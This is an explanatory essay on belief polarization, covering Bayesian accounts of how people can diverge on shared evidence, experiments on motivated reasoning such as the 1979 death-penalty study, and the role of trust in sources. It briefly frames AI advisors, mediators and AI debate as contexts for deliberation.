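# Why shared evidence can drive people apart, and what that means for AI-assisted deliberation

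## What it means for the same evidence to divide people

Belief polarization occurs when two people who disagree see the same evidence and move in opposite directions, away from each other. Psychologists have reported it in experiments since the 1970s, and economists, political scientists and philosophers have since joined them in debating whether it must involve a mistake. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) opens with an example of two doctors whose patient has either Disease 1 or Disease 2. Dr. A leans towards Disease 1 and Dr. B towards Disease 2. After both see a test result showing high cholesterol, Dr. A is surer of Disease 1 and Dr. B is surer of Disease 2.

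It looks as if one of them must have blundered. To check, we need a standard for how far a test result ought to move anybody, and the usual one is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. A person's probability for a claim before seeing the evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false (a probability of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1):

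posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A person should become more confident in the claim if the ratio is above 1, become less confident if it is below 1, and stay equally confident if it is exactly 1.

Jern and colleagues give numbers that fit Dr. A, who starts with a probability of 0.6 for Disease 1 and thinks the test result occurs 90% of the time with Disease 1 and 10% of the time with Disease 2. The likelihood ratio is 9, so Dr. A's odds rise from 1.5 to 13.5, a probability of about 0.93. If Dr. B had the same view of the test but a prior of 0.4, Dr. B's odds would rise from two-thirds to 6, a probability of about 0.86, so Dr. B should have switched to favoring Disease 1.

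Changing the priors in the example won't make the two people's beliefs move in opposite directions. In *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, an earlier version of the work, Jern, Chang and Kemp prove that this cannot happen when there are only two hypotheses and both people agree on how probable the evidence is under each. The proof multiplies one person's likelihood difference (the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, minus its probability if the claim is false) by the other's. Their beliefs move in opposite directions only if the product is negative. If they agree about the evidence, the two differences are equal, so the product is a square and cannot be negative.

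So the doctors must disagree about what the test result means, and in the example they do. High cholesterol is most probable when the patient has either Disease 1 and low blood sugar or Disease 2 and high blood sugar. The doctors have different hunches about the patient's blood sugar, so the likelihood ratio for the same test result is above 1 for Dr. A and below 1 for Dr. B.

### Words for moving apart

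In parallel updating, both people's beliefs move in the same direction. When their beliefs move in opposite directions, the change is called convergence if they get closer together and belief polarization if they get further apart. A widening gap is a broader term for any increase in the distance between two people's beliefs, whichever way each person moves. Two people can both become more confident of a claim and still end up further apart because one of them moved more.

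Researchers use "polarization" and "divergence" inconsistently. Jern and colleagues reserve "polarization" for people on opposing sides who both grow surer. They use "divergence" for any case where the stronger believer's confidence in a claim rises and the weaker believer's falls, even if both started on the same side of 0.5. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, apply "belief polarization" to any divergence after identical evidence, whether or not an ideal reasoner would show it. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions about Perceptual Bias*, describe polarization as a growing gap between people with different prior attitudes. The same result can therefore count as polarization in one paper but not in another, which explains some of the apparent contradictions in this literature.

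### Why the scale matters

Whether a gap has widened can depend on the units used to measure it. Suppose two people agree that a report has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of some claim. One starts at a probability of 0.05 and the other at 0.30. After the report they are at about 0.21 and 0.68. The gap between their probabilities has almost doubled, from 0.25 to 0.47, even though both moved in the same direction and the gap in log-odds is unchanged.

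Now take the logarithm of the odds. Multiplying odds by 5 is the same as adding about 1.61 to the (natural) log-odds, and the report adds that amount for both people. On this scale the gap does not change at all. If further independent reports of the same strength arrive, the figures run like this:

| Reports seen | First person | Second person | Gap in probability | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
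| 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 2.10 |

The gap in probability grows and then shrinks, so an experimenter who stopped after one report would see only the growth. This happens because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, so the same evidence moves a person near the middle much further than a person near either end.

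The right scale depends on the purpose. Probability matters more to someone who has to act, since a patient at 0.68 may get a treatment that a patient at 0.21 does not. Log-odds are fairer for judging how people reason, because they separate the weight a person gave to the evidence from that person's starting belief. Jern and colleagues plot their predictions in log-odds, citing several studies in which people's sense of uncertainty often tracked that scale. Many experiments use neither scale. Gelpí and colleagues, for instance, asked for ratings from −100 to +100, and it is not obvious how many points a given piece of evidence should move such a rating.

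The choice between percentage points and log-odds sometimes makes little difference. Gerber and Green compared yearly changes in how Democrats and Republicans rated American presidents, and the two parties' changes correlated at 0.77 in percentage points and 0.79 in log-odds.

People update estimates of a quantity differently from beliefs about a yes-or-no claim. In Gerber and Green's model of a voter judging how corrupt a politician is, the new estimate is the old one plus a fraction of the distance to the latest report. The fraction is larger when the voter was unsure to begin with and when the report is precise. Suppose two voters put the politician at 2 and 6 on a ten-point scale, and each moves halfway towards any report. A report of 8 moves them to 5 and 7, so the gap falls from 4 to 2. A report of 4 moves them in opposite directions, to 3 and 5, but still towards each other. If the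 first voter is surer and moves only a tenth of the way, the report of 8 leaves them at 2.6 and 7, and the gap widens to 4.4. For this reason, Gerber and Green's Bayesian prediction that partisans move the same way by about the same amount applies only to partisans who had similar amounts of information beforehand.

### What studies measure

With more than two people, researchers must also choose how to measure distance. Many experiments sort participants into two camps by their initial opinion and track the distance between the camps' average opinions. Others measure how spread out opinions are across the whole sample. Still others measure how much people dislike the other side.

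Two camps' average views can stay the same even as some of their members move apart and others move closer together. For example, six people might rate a policy from 0 to 100, with one camp at 20, 30 and 40 and the other at 60, 70 and 80. After they all read the same report, the first camp's ratings are 10, 30 and 50, and the second's are 50, 70 and 90. The averages are still 30 and 70, but the people who began at 20 and 80 have polarized, while the two who began at 40 and 60 now agree exactly.

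In *Apparent Bias*, Benoît and Dubra (2019) distinguish pairwise polarization, which concerns particular individuals, from population polarization, which is systematic. If people's reactions to the evidence are unrelated to their initial opinions, the pairs that move apart and the pairs that move closer cancel out. Benoît and Dubra point out that experimenters who infer biased reasoning rely on population polarization. The experimenters' materials are usually ambiguous enough that any two people could reasonably read them in opposite ways.

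Different measures of spread can also give different results. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) list nine senses of "polarization" and say the list is incomplete. One is the distance between the most extreme opinions, which rises from 60 to 80 in the six-person example. Another is dispersion, which takes everyone's opinion into account and for which they allow several formulas. In the example, the average distance from the mean stays at 20, but the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to extreme values, rises from about 21.6 to 25.8.

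Whether evidence divides people can also depend on whether a study measures their disagreement on one question or many. Nielsen and Stewart describe two polling experts who learn which candidates won their primaries in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. The gap between the probabilities the experts give the first party of winning the election doubles from one-sixth to one-third. But their largest disagreement over any question about the result remains one-third.

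Affective polarization, or dislike of people on the other political side, is less directly related to how evidence changes beliefs, because it is a feeling about people and needn't follow beliefs about a claim. Someone can leave a conversation with the same opinion of gun control but a better opinion of those who reject it, or can concede a point and resent the person who made it. *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* (Mehlhaff, 2025) estimates ideological and affective polarization separately for 92 countries over 49 years. An intervention that makes opponents like each other more doesn't necessarily bring their beliefs closer.

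### Why many expected agreement

Nielsen and Stewart reject what they call "the optimistic thesis about learning", the view that rational people who learn the same evidence resolve their disagreements, though two theorems lend it some support.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for some claim are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two people relied on quite different information. Common knowledge is a strong condition. Both people must know both posteriors, both must know that they both know them, and so on without end. People who tell each other their posteriors, and trust each other, meet this condition.

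The proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that the two people commonly know to contain the truth. The first person would report the same probability in every part of that set, so that probability is also the average over the whole set. The same is true of the second person. Because they share a prior, the two averages are equal, so their probabilities must match.

Aumann's example is a coin of unknown bias. Two people who think every bias equally likely each toss it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. Once they share these probabilities, each can work out what the other saw, and both settle on 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other had, one exchange may not be enough, but they will eventually agree if they keep announcing their revised probabilities.

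Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Suppose a ball carries a number from 1 to 4, all equally likely, and the claim is that the number is 1 or 4. The first person learns only whether the number is above 2. The second learns only whether it is 4. The ball is number 1, so the first person's probability is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's figure. But the second person can't rule out that the ball is number 3, in which case the first would not know whether the second's figure was 1/3 or 1. The second person therefore can't be sure that the first knows the second's figure, and the disagreement can persist.

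Aumann acknowledges that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, perhaps because they don't share priors or because they suspect each other of systematic errors. He also reports a suggestion from the psychologist Amos Tversky that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think.

Aumann's theorem assumes common priors and private information. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins studied the reverse case, in which people with different priors watch the same stream of evidence. This is closer to the situation of the two doctors. They proved that the people's opinions merge, in the sense that their forecasts of everything still to come get as close as you like. Parmigiani (2012) summarizes the result in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree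 given enough common data".

"Not too opinionated" means that neither person gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible, whether a single claim or a whole sequence of future observations. This matters because a prior of zero stays at zero whatever likelihood ratio multiplies it. "Enough" means an endless stream of evidence. Even then, the guarantee is only that each person assigns probability 1 to their opinions merging, which is slightly weaker than saying they must merge.

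A simulation in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture in computational economics, gives an idea of the pace. Two agents watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts with a probability of about 0.11 for heads and the other with about 0.89. After 600 tosses their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about 0.01. Their largest disagreement over any event in the whole future sequence has fallen too, but from 0.99 to 0.23, which is still a fair amount. (Strictly, Blackwell and Dubins' theorem does not cover a coin with one fixed bias, and QuantEcon relies on a related result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, for this run.)

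According to Nielsen and Stewart, results of this kind reassured Bayesians that science can still be objective when people start from personal opinions. The results are less reassuring about an experiment in which people read two short studies in an afternoon, because a theorem about the long run allows the gap to grow at first, as it did for the two people who started at 0.05 and 0.30.

People now encounter evidence and each other's opinions partly through AI systems. An AI advisor is a chatbot that one person consults about a question. An AI mediator reads a group's views and drafts statements meant to win wide agreement. In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them.

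## The case that biased reasoning drives people apart

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave the best-known explanation for belief polarization in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They argued that people with strong opinions take confirming evidence "at face value" and examine contrary evidence critically, a habit they called biased assimilation. They thought this habit could lead people to see even random data as support for their preconceptions, strengthening them. They tested their explanation with an experiment on the death penalty.

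### The death-penalty experiment

According to Guess and Coppock (2020), who later repeated the experiment, Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm, consistent views. Half favored capital punishment, believed that it deterred murder and thought the research supported them. The other half took the opposite view on all three points.

Each student read about two studies that the experimenters had made up. One concluded that the death penalty deters murder, and the other that it does not. They also differed in method, with one following murder rates over time and the other comparing states with and without the death penalty. In the state comparison that Guess and Coppock used when they repeated the experiment, the state with the death penalty had the higher murder rate in eight of ten pairs of neighboring states. Lord and colleagues varied which conclusion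 and which method came first, so each method supported deterrence for some students and undermined it for others. A general preference for one method therefore couldn't explain the results.

Students began with a card that gave only the first study's result. They rated how much it had changed their attitude to capital punishment and their belief in deterrence, on scales from −8 to 8. A second card described the study's method and some criticisms of it. The students then rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, explained their answers in short essays, and rated these changes in attitude and belief again. They then repeated these steps with the other study.

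| Average rating (−8 to 8) | Supporters of capital punishment | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: pro-deterrence study | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: anti-deterrence study | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: pro-deterrence study | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: anti-deterrence study | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Attitude change, result only: pro-deterrence study | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Attitude change, result only: anti-deterrence study | −0.7 | −0.9 |
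| Attitude change, after details: pro-deterrence study | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| Attitude change, after details: anti-deterrence study | 0.7 | −0.8 |

Both groups preferred the study that agreed with them, although opponents were not very impressed with either. More surprisingly, the bottom half of the table shows that when students had seen only a result, both groups reported moving toward that result, though each moved further for the result it liked. The groups moved in opposite directions after they read the details and criticisms. Supporters then reported that even the anti-deterrence study had made them more favorable to capital punishment. Over both studies combined, supporters reported moving 1.5 points toward capital punishment and opponents 1.7 points away from it.

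These figures are the students' own reports of how much their attitudes had changed. Lord and colleagues did not compare attitudes measured before and after the reading. Someone who has just written an essay defending a view may feel surer of it even if their attitude hasn't changed, and later replications that measured attitudes before and after did not find polarization. The students' ratings of the two studies don't rely on self-reported change, so the experiment is better evidence of biased assimilation than of belief polarization.

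According to Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, Lord and colleagues accepted that people may properly trust one study more than another partly because of what they already believe about the death penalty. The mistake is to treat that judgment as new support for the belief. Rabin and Schrag compare it to marking an exam. A teacher may reasonably read an unclear answer generously because the student is usually good. But if the teacher then takes the high mark as further evidence that the student is good, the teacher has counted the earlier opinion twice. Bayesians have since disputed whether the 1979 students made this mistake or reasonably started from different background beliefs.

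### Closer scrutiny and selective search

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, tried to observe the bias as it happened. They ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 students from introductory political science courses at Stony Brook University. The topics were affirmative action and gun control, and the arguments came from real campaign groups and parties. Taber and Lodge asked the same six attitude questions before and after each task, which avoids the self-report problem.

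Their theory is that people engage in motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. They think a political topic arouses a feeling before it brings any facts to mind, and that the feeling then shapes people's thinking. They believe most people try hard to be fair but often can't, and they don't accuse people of lying to themselves. The researchers told the students to set their feelings aside and warned them that they would have to explain the issue to others, which should have encouraged them to be even-handed.

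In one task the students rated the strength of eight arguments, four on each side, while a computer timed them. They spent a second or two longer on arguments they disagreed with, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was much larger among students with strong attitudes and good political knowledge, who spent 25% to 50% longer on those arguments. In the second experiment Taber and Lodge also asked students what thoughts had come to mind. Unwelcome arguments prompted far more thoughts than welcome ones, and almost all the thoughts about unwelcome arguments were hostile.

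This suggests how a balanced set of arguments could leave a reader more extreme. The reader accepts the four welcome arguments more or less as they stand, but looks for objections to each unwelcome one. Those objections are new points in favor of the reader's side, so the reader ends up with more support for it than the page supplied.

Another task tested selective search. Students saw a board of 16 hidden arguments, each labeled with its source, and could open eight. Politically knowledgeable students picked sources on their own side 70% to 75% of the time. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control opened on average six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and only two from the other side. Because selective search gives people different evidence, it helps explain why they bring such different background beliefs to the evidence they share. It can't by itself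 explain why that shared evidence divides them.

To test for polarization, Taber and Lodge measured how strongly students' later attitudes depended on their earlier ones. A slope above 1 means that people on both sides moved outwards. For the most knowledgeable third of students who rated arguments on affirmative action, the slope was 1.27, so their attitudes became about 27% more extreme. Students with lopsided ratings of the arguments also polarized, while those with even-handed ratings did not. Each group had only about 40 people, and several of the gun-control results were significant only at the lenient 10% level. Since nobody assigned students to be biased or knowledgeable, other differences between them might explain part of the pattern.

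Taber and Lodge themselves have some sympathy for a kinder reading, in which a person who has thought carefully about an issue is right to distrust claims from political opponents. They suggest that "skepticism" might then be a better word than "bias".

The students may also have already heard the standard arguments about gun control and rejected some of them for good reasons, in which case their low ratings in the laboratory might just reflect that earlier thinking. Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this problem in *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization* by using less familiar issues, including fracking and the gold standard. Their 3,001 participants, recruited online, chose a side, then read eight reasons for it, eight against it, or all sixteen. They also said whether each reason was new to them.

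Most people kept their original position whichever reasons they read. They rated reasons on their own side more highly, even after Stanley and colleagues controlled for how much people already knew and whether they had seen the reasons before. In many cases, people who read both sides and kept their position became more confident in it. That last result leaves out everyone who changed their mind. Because those people moved furthest towards the other side, excluding them makes the group look more entrenched than it was.

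### Protecting a group identity

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) think group membership motivates people to interpret evidence about fracking or gun control in a particular way. One citizen's mistaken belief about climate change has almost no effect on the climate. But if friends and colleagues treat beliefs about it as a sign of loyalty, a citizen who holds the "wrong" one could lose their trust. It can therefore make sense for each individual to interpret evidence in the group's favor, even though everyone suffers when whole groups do it. Kahan and colleagues call this identity-protective cognition. They think it affects only a few issues, and point out that Americans aren't divided over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections.

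If this is right, better education in science and statistics may not help, because people who are good with numbers would be better at finding support for their own side. Kahan and colleagues tested this prediction on 1,111 American adults. They measured each person's numeracy, meaning skill with quantitative information and willingness to use it, then asked them all to interpret a small table of results.

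Some participants saw a table showing whether patients who used a new skin cream got better or worse. Others saw one showing whether crime rose or fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. Every version used the same numbers, but the researchers swapped the column headings in some to reverse the correct answer.

The puzzle was designed to mislead people who look only at the biggest number. Suppose (these are not the experiment's figures) that 200 patients who used the cream improved and 80 got worse, while 100 patients who didn't use it improved and 20 got worse. The patients who used the cream fared worse, because 2.5 of them improved for every one who got worse, compared with 5 among those who didn't use it. But the cream looks effective to someone who notices only that 200 is more than 80 or 100.

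Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. In the top tenth for numeracy, 75% were right about the skin cream but only 57% were right about the gun ban. The difference came from politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated that highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their side than when it didn't, compared with 25 points for less numerate partisans. On the skin cream problem, the parties did not differ meaningfully.

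The 20-point increase with numeracy is the striking part of the result, but also the least certain. Its margin of error was 16 points, so the true increase could have been as small as 4. The experiment also tested whether people could read a table correctly, not whether reading it changed their beliefs about gun control.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the finding. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, Persson and colleagues (2021) published their plan in advance and used a sample large enough to detect the effect, but did not find it. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues got a mixed result when they gave 746 Western Europeans a similar task about immigration policy. Participants read the data in line with their cultural outlook, but the most numerate were no more polarized than the rest. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) counts that study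 and four others as failures to find the effect.

Kahan has objected to some claims of failed replication. In emails published as *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), he argued that it was misleading to call one team's study a failed replication, because it used a different design and a sample that differed in size and in its spread of numeracy and political views. That's a fair objection to that study, but a 2023 study by Stagnaro and colleagues took such concerns into account and still found no sign that skill with numbers makes partisan bias worse, according to *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*. That claim now looks doubtful. The simpler claim that partisans misread unwelcome data is better supported, since it doesn't depend on numeracy and Connor and colleagues did find evidence for it.

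### How first impressions grow

In the experiments described so far, the two sides already disagreed when they arrived. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty may always have interpreted ambiguous evidence differently, for reasons unconnected with their current opinions. Rabin and Schrag therefore put more weight on a 1983 experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross, who created the initial disagreement themselves.

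Darley and Gross asked 70 undergraduates to judge the school abilities of a nine-year-old girl. Some saw a video of her playing in a well-off suburb and read that her parents were college graduates with white-collar jobs. The others saw her in a poor inner-city neighborhood and read that her parents had blue-collar jobs. Half of each group then estimated her reading level, and the averages were grade 4.29 for the suburban version and 3.90 for the inner-city version. The rest first watched another video, identical for both groups, in which the girl answered questions with mixed success. Their averages were 4.67 and 3.71. Seeing the same evidence more than doubled the gap, from 0.39 to 0.96 of a grade.

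Rabin and Schrag built a mathematical model of this process. A person starts out thinking that two hypotheses, A and B, are equally likely. Signals then arrive one at a time, each with a probability θ (more than one half) of pointing to the true hypothesis. A person who currently leans one way always reads supportive signals correctly, but misreads a contrary signal as supportive with probability q. Someone who leans neither way reads every signal correctly. Apart from this the person follows Bayes' rule perfectly, without knowing that any misreading has occurred:

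odds for A = (θ / (1 − θ))^(signals read as A − signals read as B)

For example, suppose two teachers are trying to work out whether Marta or Bart is the smarter pupil. θ is 0.75, so each signal multiplies or divides the odds by 3, and q is 0.5. Ms. Lee's first impression favors Marta and Mr. Cole's favors Bart. They then watch the same four lessons, in which the pupils take turns doing better. Suppose each teacher misreads the first contrary signal and reads the next one correctly.

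| Pupil who did better | Ms. Lee's reading | Ms. Lee's probability for Marta | Mr. Cole's reading | Mr. Cole's probability for Marta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (first impression) | Marta | 0.75 | Bart | 0.25 |
| Bart | Marta (misread) | 0.90 | Bart | 0.10 |
| Marta | Marta | 0.96 | Bart (misread) | 0.04 |
| Bart | Bart | 0.90 | Bart | 0.01 |
| Marta | Marta | 0.96 | Marta | 0.04 |

The four lessons are evenly balanced, so two unbiased teachers would have finished where they started, at 0.75 and 0.25. Instead, Ms. Lee ends up almost certain of Marta and Mr. Cole almost certain of Bart. If the teachers' misreadings are independent, the gap widens in 15 cases out of 16 and stays the same in the other.

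More evidence doesn't always fix the problem. Suppose Bart is smarter but a teacher favors Marta. The teacher will read a signal as favoring Marta if it really does (probability 0.25) or if it favors Bart and the teacher misreads it (0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375). The total is 0.625, so most of the evidence seems to the teacher to support the wrong pupil, and the teacher's confidence in Marta tends to grow. This happens whenever q, thechance of misreading a signal that favors Bart, is greater than 1 − 1/(2θ), where θ is the chance that a signal favors the smarter pupil. In this example the threshold is one third.

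Rabin and Schrag calculate that a person with these values of θ and q, starting with no opinion, has about a 13% chance of ending up certain of the wrong hypothesis after an endless stream of signals. Their formulas put the chance at about 48% if the first signal points the wrong way and about 2% if it points the right way. Blackwell and Dubins' theorem about opinions merging no longer applies, because these two people see the same signals but record different ones, so they are no longer learning from the same evidence.

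With q still at 0.5, clearer evidence cuts the chance of permanent error from 34% when signals are right 60% of the time to 2% when they are right 90% of the time. The model also implies that people who have recently changed their minds tend to be too unsure of their new view, because they were misreading evidence against the old one while they held it.

All this follows only if people misread evidence the way the model assumes. Rabin and Schrag took that assumption from the psychological experiments, so the model isn't independent evidence that the experiments are right. It does show that a modest, ordinary bias would be enough to drive people far apart.

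### How common the bias is

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 American experiments with more than 18,000 participants to measure partisan bias and see whether one side has more of it. It included only experiments that gave people matching information with a different political slant. In one, Democrats and Republicans judged the same welfare policy, which the experimenter attributed to one party or the other. Taber and Lodge's experiments did not qualify, because their arguments for and against each policy differed in content.

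People judged information more favorably when it suited their politics. The average correlation was 0.245, where 0 would mean no bias. The effect was consistent but modest, with politics explaining roughly 6% of the variation in people's judgments. The correlations for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) were so close that Ditto and colleagues concluded the two sides were equally biased.

Jonathan Baron and John Jost disputed this in *False Equivalence* (2019). They argued that researchers had not chosen the issues and materials in these experiments to compare the two sides, and that many of their choices would have hidden any difference. They also denied that the experiments had shown an irrational bias, because someone with good reasons for a belief should be more suspicious of a study that contradicts it.

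Ditto and colleagues anticipated the second objection. They excluded experiments that measured only people's general political attitudes and focused on how people judged the information itself. They acknowledged that this made a rational explanation less plausible but did not rule it out. A 2022 study by Guay and Johnston gives some support to their comparison between the sides. Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues, who re-examined that study, quote its finding of "little evidence" that conservatives are more prone to politically motivated reasoning.

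Whether the bias is real matters more for belief polarization than which side is more biased. Even if only one side misjudged a balanced set of evidence, that side would move further from the other. The two sides would move in opposite directions only if both misjudged it.

Moral conviction, the sense that an issue is a matter of right and wrong, may strengthen the bias, as party loyalty does. In a two-stage survey experiment reported in *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026), American adults rated scientific findings and expert recommendations more favorably when these agreed with their own policy views, and the bias was strongest on issues they saw in moral terms. As moral conviction rose, people became more generous towards the science and expert advice they agreed with. This differs slightly from Taber and Lodge's account, in which people put most of their effort into attacking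 what they disliked. There was little sign that the effect changed people's attitudes to science and scientists in general, even among those with the strongest convictions.

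## The case that rational people can diverge on the same evidence

People can drift apart on shared evidence even if they aren't biased. The two doctors with the cholesterol test, for instance, both followed Bayes' rule. Jern and colleagues worked out when this can happen, and argued that the students in the death-penalty experiment may have been reasoning well.

One of their examples is a chess game. Smith and Jones leave an unfinished game in the faculty lounge, and Alice and Bob glance at the board and see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she becomes more confident that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he becomes more confident that Jones is. They agree about the position and what a good position implies, and disagree only about who is playing which color.

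### When a second factor shapes the evidence

Jern and colleagues draw such situations as Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each point stands for something uncertain and an arrow from one point to another means that the first affects how probable the second is. They assume that two people agree on the arrows and the probabilities that go with them. The people can disagree only about the points that no arrow leads into, which represent their background beliefs.

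They then classify every network that links a hypothesis, some evidence and one further factor. In some of these, the further factor affects the evidence only through the hypothesis. For instance, a gene might make a disease more likely, and the disease might make a positive test more likely. Two people can disagree about whether the patient has the gene, and therefore about whether the patient has the disease. But they agree on how likely a positive test is if the patient has the disease, and how likely it is if the patient doesn't. They therefore share a likelihood ratio and must update in the same direction.

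In the other networks, some factor affects the evidence by a path that doesn't go through the hypothesis. In the doctors' case that factor is blood sugar, and in the chess game it is the color of Smith's pieces. People who disagree about the factor expect different evidence even when they assume the same hypothesis is true, so their likelihood ratios can fall on opposite sides of 1.

Moving toward each other and moving apart both require two people to react in opposite ways to the same evidence, so a network that rules out one rules out the other. The classification therefore also undermines the common view that people can rationally move toward each other but not apart. If Alice had started out favoring Jones and Bob had started out favoring Smith, the same chess board could have brought them closer together.

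To check that divergence didn't depend on carefully chosen numbers, Jern and colleagues filled in the second kind of network with random probabilities, 20,000 times per simulation. The two simulated people diverged in about 5% to 12% of trials. These figures don't estimate how often people rationally diverge in real life, because random networks aren't a sample of real disagreements.

### A Bayesian reading of the death-penalty experiment

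Jern and colleagues offer two ways the 1979 students could have polarized without bias. In the first, the extra factor is what most experts believe. Suppose a study finds the truth 90% of the time if most experts are right about the death penalty, but does no better than a coin toss if most are wrong, because their prejudices interfere. Alice gives deterrence a probability of 0.8 but thinks the chance that most experts agree with her is only 0.2. Bob gives deterrence a probability of 0.2 and also thinks most experts probably disagree with him.

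Alice and Bob each read one study against deterrence and then one in favor. Such a conflict has a probability of 0.25 if the experts are wrong (0.5 × 0.5) but only 0.09 if they are right (0.1 × 0.9). Alice thinks the experts are probably wrong if the death penalty deters murder and probably right if it doesn't. For her, the conflict therefore supports deterrence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Bob believes the reverse about the experts, so for him the conflict is equally strong evidence against deterrence.

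| | Alice's probability for deterrence | Bob's probability for deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After the study against deterrence | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| After both studies | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The middle row also matches, though not perfectly, the students' tendency to move toward the first result they saw. When the pro-deterrence study came first, supporters became slightly surer of deterrence after reading the opposing study. Lord and colleagues did not report how much individual answers varied, so it is hard to know whether this increase was due to chance.

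Alice counts her belief about deterrence only once, because her likelihood ratio of 1.8 depends on her view of the experts and would be the same if her prior for deterrence were 0.1. Lord and colleagues' complaint that the students counted their beliefs twice therefore doesn't apply to her.

This reading has a serious weakness. Lord and colleagues picked students who thought the research supported their view, whereas Alice and Bob each think that most experts disagree with them. A student could believe both, but that would be odd. If Alice and Bob instead each assign a probability of 0.8 to the experts agreeing with them, the same calculation brings them closer together, to 0.69 and 0.31.

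The second reading avoids the problem. The death penalty's effect has four possible strengths, from very weak to very strong, and people call it "effective" if its strength is in the upper half. Alice thinks a very strong effect is most likely, and Bob thinks a very weak one is. They both read two studies, one that finds a very strong effect and one that finds a very weak effect. Each treats the result that seems less plausible to them as a fluke, without having to distrust the experts. Alice's probability for "effective" rises from 0.80 to 0.85, and Bob's falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

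A single piece of evidence can also divide people. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson, people read a story in which church leaders covered up evidence against the divinity of Jesus. Strong believers became more certain of their faith, and weak believers became less certain. Jern and colleagues suggest that many Christians expect the world to challenge a true faith, while a secular reader expects a true faith to face few such challenges. With their illustrative numbers, a believer's confidence rises from 0.82 to 0.87 and a skeptic's falls from 0.18 to 0.14.

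Jern and colleagues don't claim that any of these explanations is correct. They say only that the experiments can't rule them out, because nobody asked the participants what they assumed. (They also ran an experiment of their own, in which they controlled the assumptions and some participants updated as predicted.)

### Trust in the source

Often the extra factor is whether to believe the source. Suppose two people start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for a claim, and a source reports that the claim is true. A reliable source is right 90% of the time. An unreliable source is pure noise, so it is right half the time. If t is a person's source trust, the likelihood ratio of the report is

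(0.9t + 0.5(1 − t)) / (0.1t + 0.5(1 − t))

With trust of 0.8, the ratio is 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6, and with trust of 0.3, it is 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6. The first two rows of the table use these ratios. In the last row, an unreliable source is worse than noise because it reports the opposite of the truth 90% of the time.

| Unreliable source | Trust of first and second person | First person (from 0.60) | Second person (from 0.40) | Gap (from 0.20) |
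|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Pure noise | 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Usually the opposite of the truth | 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

When the two people trust the source equally, the report brings their probabilities closer. When they don't, the gap grows even though both become more confident in the claim, so this is not belief polarization. If a source can be uninformative but not misleading, a single report can never make anyone less confident, because the likelihood ratio stays above 1 for any trust above zero. The second person can become less confident only if the source might be misleading and, in this example, their trust is below 0.5. The arithmetic is the same whether the source is a newspaper, a scientist or an AI advisor.

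The report changes people's trust as well as their beliefs. In the second row, the first person already leaned toward the claim, so hearing it raises their trust in the source slightly, from 0.80 to 0.82. The second person leaned against the claim, so their trust falls from 0.30 to 0.26. They polarize about the source even though they move in the same direction on the claim.

When two sources contradict each other, people can polarize about a claim even if an unreliable source is only noise. Suppose two people both start at 0.5. The first trusts source A at 0.8 and source B at 0.3, and the second does the reverse. If A reports that the claim is true and B reports that it is false, the first person's probability rises to 0.74 and the second's falls to 0.26. In general, differences in trust alone can drive people apart, even if they start with the same view of the question and agree on everything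 else. Henderson and Alexander Gebharter published this result in 2021, and Henderson (2026) describes it in *Polarization and Disagreement*.

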